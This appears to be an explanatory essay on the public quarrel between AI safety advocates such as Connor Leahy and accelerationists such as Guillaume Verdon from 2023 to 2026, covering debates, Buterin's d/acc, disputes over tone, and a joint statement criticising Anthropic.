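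In Boeree's *Anti-Debate Daniel Kokotajlo and Dean Ball on AI policy*, the two guests first debated whether governments should regulate advanced AI, then had to make the best case for each other's views, and then attack their own. Under those rules, Verdon would have had to explain what is wrong with waiting when he can't say what he is waiting for, and Leahy would have had to explain who could be trusted to enforce a limit on everybody's computing power.

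## The debate within the 2023–2024 quarrel over accelerating AI

By the time Leahy and Verdon debated in February 2024, their camps had been arguing in public for about eleven months. On 11 March 2023, three days before OpenAI released GPT-4, the podcast Moment of Zen published *Effective Accelerationism and the AI Safety Debate* (2023). Verdon, appearing as Beff Jezos, and Bayeslord, another anonymous founder of e/acc, discussed AI safety with Erik Torenberg, Dan Romero and Nathan Labenz. They had named their movement, then less than a year old, in response to effective altruism, whose members try to work out how to do the most good. Many effective altruists had concluded that this meant preventing an AI catastrophe.

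In September 2023 Liron Shapira debated a group of accelerationists, including Verdon and Bayeslord, in a live audio room on X. The recording lasts nearly four hours. According to the chapter list at Doom Debates, they began with "foom", the idea that an AI could improve itself explosively fast. Verdon joined 68 minutes in. Later they discussed whether machines with a galaxy of resources available would bother to exterminate humans, and how hard it is to build an off button that works. The last chapter is titled "Why Liron is 'e/acc at Heart'", presumably because Shapira likes technology in general but makes an exception for superintelligence.

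The crisis at OpenAI two months later did far more to embitter the quarrel. On 17 November the company's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him had lost their seats. Some of those directors had ties to effective altruism, so many accelerationists saw the dismissal as an attempt by safety advocates to seize the leading AI company, although the board had not given safety as its reason. *E/acc and the political compass of AI war*, a forum post written just after Verdon's unmasking in December, calls the affair a "coup-countercoup". The post, which is sympathetic to Verdon, notes that people on the Alignment Forum, where safety researchers discuss their work, now feared e/acc would grow from a meme into a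 real force.

### Buterin's middle position

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a compromise he called d/acc in late November 2023. The "d" can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or "differential", meaning that people should speed up some technologies more than others. He took the dangers of AI seriously, but he disliked that many plans for avoiding them would give a small group "extreme and opaque power" in the hope that the group would behave well.

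Buterin doubted that people would trust anyone to carry out either of two plans. The first was for a multinational consortium to build superintelligent AI. He thought the consortium would become a minimal world government if it succeeded. The second was a "pivotal act", in which an AI intervenes once to rearrange the world so that humans stay in charge from then on. He ran nine small polls on Twitter, asking whether respondents would rather see one body monopolise AI with a ten-year head start or see AI delayed by ten years for everybody. The body varied between polls, and included companies, governments and international organisations. Most respondents chose the delay in all nine polls, by at least two to one in seven of them.

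Poll respondents had to choose between a monopoly and a delay, and many would accept a ten-year delay. That is awkward for anyone on Leahy's side who wants a single trusted authority to build the technology, and it doesn't help Verdon much either. But the polls did not include the option Verdon wanted, which was for many competitors to continue at full speed, so they can't show how popular it would have been.

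Buterin also warned against expecting markets to keep power spread out. Ethereum runs on several interchangeable programs, and if most of the network depends on one of them, a single bug in it can do enormous damage. The most popular program, Prysm, had fallen from above 70 per cent of the network to under 45 per cent, but only because people had worked together to reduce its share, which Buterin said was "not some automatic market process".

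The weakest part of d/acc is its long-term plan. Buterin thought that somebody would eventually build a superintelligence unless a world government could catch every small group experimenting on its own hardware. He believed unaided humans could not compete with such a machine, so he wanted people to merge with computers, starting with brain-computer interfaces. A commenter on the forum post replied that human-machine hybrids were very unlikely to stay competitive without "a massive deliberate slowdown" of AI. If the commenter is right, d/acc needs somebody to enforce a slowdown, but Buterin devised d/acc largely to avoid giving anyone that much power.

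The forum poster still thought d/acc was the closest thing to an acceptable compromise and expected it to grow, though it had few followers so far. It gave people who feared both AI and a world government a position they could support. The debate between Leahy and Verdon, a little over two months later, also eased tensions briefly, before Verdon accused Leahy of calling for violence.

### The argument over manners

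In the comments under Mowshowitz's review, one reader worried that a "culture-war-like" conflict was developing among safety advocates as well as accelerationists. Others had tried to draw the community around LessWrong into such fights before, and it had mostly stayed out. This time its members were easier to provoke because they cared about the subject and about what outsiders thought of it. The reader feared that the conflict would harm their judgement and future AI policy.

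The reader proposed correcting bad arguments whichever side made them. An argument can be "locally invalid", meaning that a step does not follow, even when its conclusion is true. The reader argued that safety advocates who would object to such an argument against themselves should also object when an ally uses one against e/acc, and that the best-known advocates should set the example. One of Leahy's defenders had already done something like this by calling the headshot remark rude. It is a good rule, but it is hard to follow on X because correcting an ally annoys friends and gives opponents something to quote.

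Another commenter advised leaving the platform, arguing that nobody can have a meaningful exchange there and that the temptation to answer Jezos is too strong. The commenter wanted only calm, polished people to speak for AI safety, and cited the film *Don't Look Up*, in which the public stops listening to a scientist after she loses her temper on television while warning of a comet. Another user voted the comment down for drawing lessons from fiction, "in the spirit of pointing out local invalidities", but allowed that the lesson might be true and asked for real examples.

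Another commenter thought Leahy's combative public manner made AI safety look bad, and that people who are serious about saving the world should work on being likeable. The commenter wrote that Yudkowsky had some fairly minor personality flaws in the 2000s, and that as a result about a dozen people still spend far too much of their time hating him, while Nick Bostrom attracts much less hatred. If everything went well, the commenter wrote, Leahy's admirers would look back on him as very "based", but the commenter doubted that his manner would help things go well. However, a dozen persistent enemies is a fairly small drawback to becoming the best-known advocate of a cause, and the comparison with Bostrom leaves out anyone whom Yudkowsky's bluntness won over.

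Effective altruists had a similar disagreement about whether to engage with e/acc. One thought it was best ignored because its arguments were unusually bad and its members not very powerful. Another pointed out that the chief executive of the software company Notion and the president of Y Combinator, which funds start-ups, now identified as e/acc, and warned that if nobody answered the movement, it might persuade people who would have listened to a good reply. A third argued that e/acc relied on image and rhetoric and that its critics had to confront it on those terms. For example, this person said, accelerationists portrayed people who worried about AI as weak and fearful but were themselves eager to submit to machines.

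Leahy later gave Beasley, the host of the Modern CTO podcast, an example of a blunt remark that worked. He had been on a panel of about ten people in Amsterdam, where everyone else was at least 20 years older than he was. After the others had repeated the same political arguments for over an hour, Leahy spoke for the first time. He told them that none of his friends had children and asked whether they knew how hard you have to abuse a mammal before it stops reproducing. By his account, the whole conversation changed, and several of the older panellists said they hadn't realised. Beasley saw the clip on Instagram and invited him onto the show, where he warned about AI.

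The remark was memorable, but it wasn't an accusation against anyone in the room. Leahy told Beasley that left and right should agree that something was wrong before arguing about causes. When he yelled at Verdon for having no plan, he gave listeners who liked Verdon a reason to take sides.

Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, is harsher and names people. She told Shapira that she had called the philosopher Joe Carlsmith a sellout for joining Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. "You don't get to be serious about safety and work at Anthropic," she said. She also described what Mowshowitz does as regulatory capture, the term for an industry gaining control of the rules that should restrain it. There is a reasonable case for this approach, because if a company's reputation for safety depends partly on respected people working there, being polite about their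 choice helps the company. But the approach hurts anyone inside who is trying to make the work safer and might have listened to a friendlier critic.

### The accelerationist account

Many accelerationists said the quarrel arose because safety advocates wanted power. *E/acc and the political compass of AI war* described "quasi-Masonic" networks of non-profits that embed themselves in established institutions to gain the force of law, and presented e/acc as one of the "antibodies" that ordinary culture and industry develop against their centralising drive. It also treated Verdon's unmasking as an attempt to steer culture from above, though a business magazine, not a safety group, had unmasked him.

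Verdon gave Manifold a more psychological version in 2026. He said that doomers cannot live with uncertainty, so they want to "kill variance" and settle for a future they can control. He thought this would also kill progress, and appealed to the work of the biologist Ronald Fisher. In the simplest version of Fisher's theorem, each type in a population grows at its own constant rate $m$, and the average rate $\bar{m}$ changes like this:

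$$\frac{d\bar{m}}{dt} = \operatorname{Var}(m)$$

A population's average improves at a rate equal to its variance, so a population whose members are all alike does not improve. Verdon applies the same idea to companies, policies and cultures. Steve Hsu, the physicist who hosts Manifold, objected that doomers would accept plenty of variance if they could cut off the worst outcomes for humans. Verdon answered that this is impossible because the extreme events that cause the worst outcomes also bring the great breakthroughs.

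But Fisher's theorem works because worse types become rarer while better ones take over, which requires that the better ones survive the others' failures. When a start-up goes bust or a city tries a foolish policy, other start-ups and cities survive. If Leahy is right about powerful AI, one failure could kill everyone and leave nothing to select from.

Hsu then argued that anyone who wants to stop dangerous AI must stop it everywhere, because if Singapore alone carried on, Singapore would win. That would take a world government, and whoever ran it would decide which AI systems exist and could therefore control the rest of humanity. Verdon agreed and added that centralised power attracts people who seek it for themselves. In the worst case he could imagine, a world government uses its single AI to manipulate the public, and democracy becomes an illusion. He said he would rather die than let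 that happen.

The first step is doubtful. A permanent ban enforced even in private homes might well need a world government, but enforcing a limit on the largest training runs would require monitoring only the organisations that could afford them. Although such a limit would get harder to enforce as computing became cheaper, it might still buy time, which is why Leahy wanted it.

Verdon agreed with Hsu that most doomers mean well, and said the problem was probably "their bosses or their boss's boss". He meant people who exploit others' wish to do good, for instance by founding a lab in the name of safety, building the most powerful AI there and then pushing the idealists aside. He thought Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was a good person but too trusting, and that someone worse could take over the company. The US government had just restricted one of Anthropic's models, which Verdon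 took as proof that centralised power had already backfired on the people who built it.

This account is partly true. AI safety advocates do want laws, and some people close to them sat on OpenAI's board. But those directors lost to the staff and the chief executive in less than a week, which suggests that their institutional power was rather weak. Accelerationists also use institutions. Shakeel Hashim and Veronica Irwin reported in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (2026) that the campaign fund Leading the Future started in 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and set out to discourage AI regulation. By October 2026 it was struggling. It had reported no new donations in the latest quarter, and pro-safety funds had become a major force.

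### The quarrel in 2025 and 2026

On 30 December 2025 Shapira released the recording of his 2023 debate with Verdon. In the notes he wrote that it was the only time Verdon had "ever not been too chicken to debate me". He added that the debate had made him realise that arguing about AI doom was his calling, and that he had started his show nine months later. Verdon's debate with Leahy shows that he was not afraid of the subject, but he may well have been avoiding Shapira.

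Verdon's manner had softened a little by the following year. He gave his Manifold interview at a Berkeley conference full of people who fear AI, and said he had come to challenge them and be challenged, in the hope of a synthesis. Yet when Hsu asked what he says to someone at a party who worries that AI will kill everyone, he said he asks whether they have an anxiety disorder, then said he was joking. He also claimed that people who dwell on doom make it more likely. That can happen, as when research on dangerous viruses leads to a leak, but people also have to think about a danger to prepare for it.

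Leahy moved to Washington for ControlAI, which campaigns for laws on AI, and took up the idea of banning superintelligence outright. "I cut my hair," he told Beasley. "Look, man, they're domesticating me." One commenter had wanted him to work on his image. He was lobbying openly, and Leading the Future was trying to influence the same politicians, but an accelerationist might still say they had predicted that a safety advocate would lobby in the capital.

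On 18 November 2026, two years and nine months after the debate, Leahy and Verdon both signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*. George Hotz, Max Tegmark and Shapira's guest Elmore also signed. The signatories accuse Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build such AI first, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. They call it "not a safe AI company" and urge people to reject its attempt to "amass power in the name of the greater good". The organisers published the text the day before Anthropic's shares began trading and called the signatories a "rare coalition" (Center for AI Safety, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company*, 2026). *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

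Dan Hendrycks, who directs the centre, said that the members of the coalition "disagree on almost everything", according to Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*. The signatories object to Anthropic's lobbying for "self-serving regulation", a phrase that people can endorse whether they think there is too much regulation or too little. It suits Verdon, who fears that big AI companies will write the rules to shut out rivals. The centre's own complaint, as Constantin reports it, was that Anthropic had lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

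The statement contains no proposal for what should happen instead. Verdon had told Manifold that the way to prevent one company from dominating was to spread the most powerful AI as widely as possible, through open source and rival labs. Leahy wanted nobody to build superintelligence.
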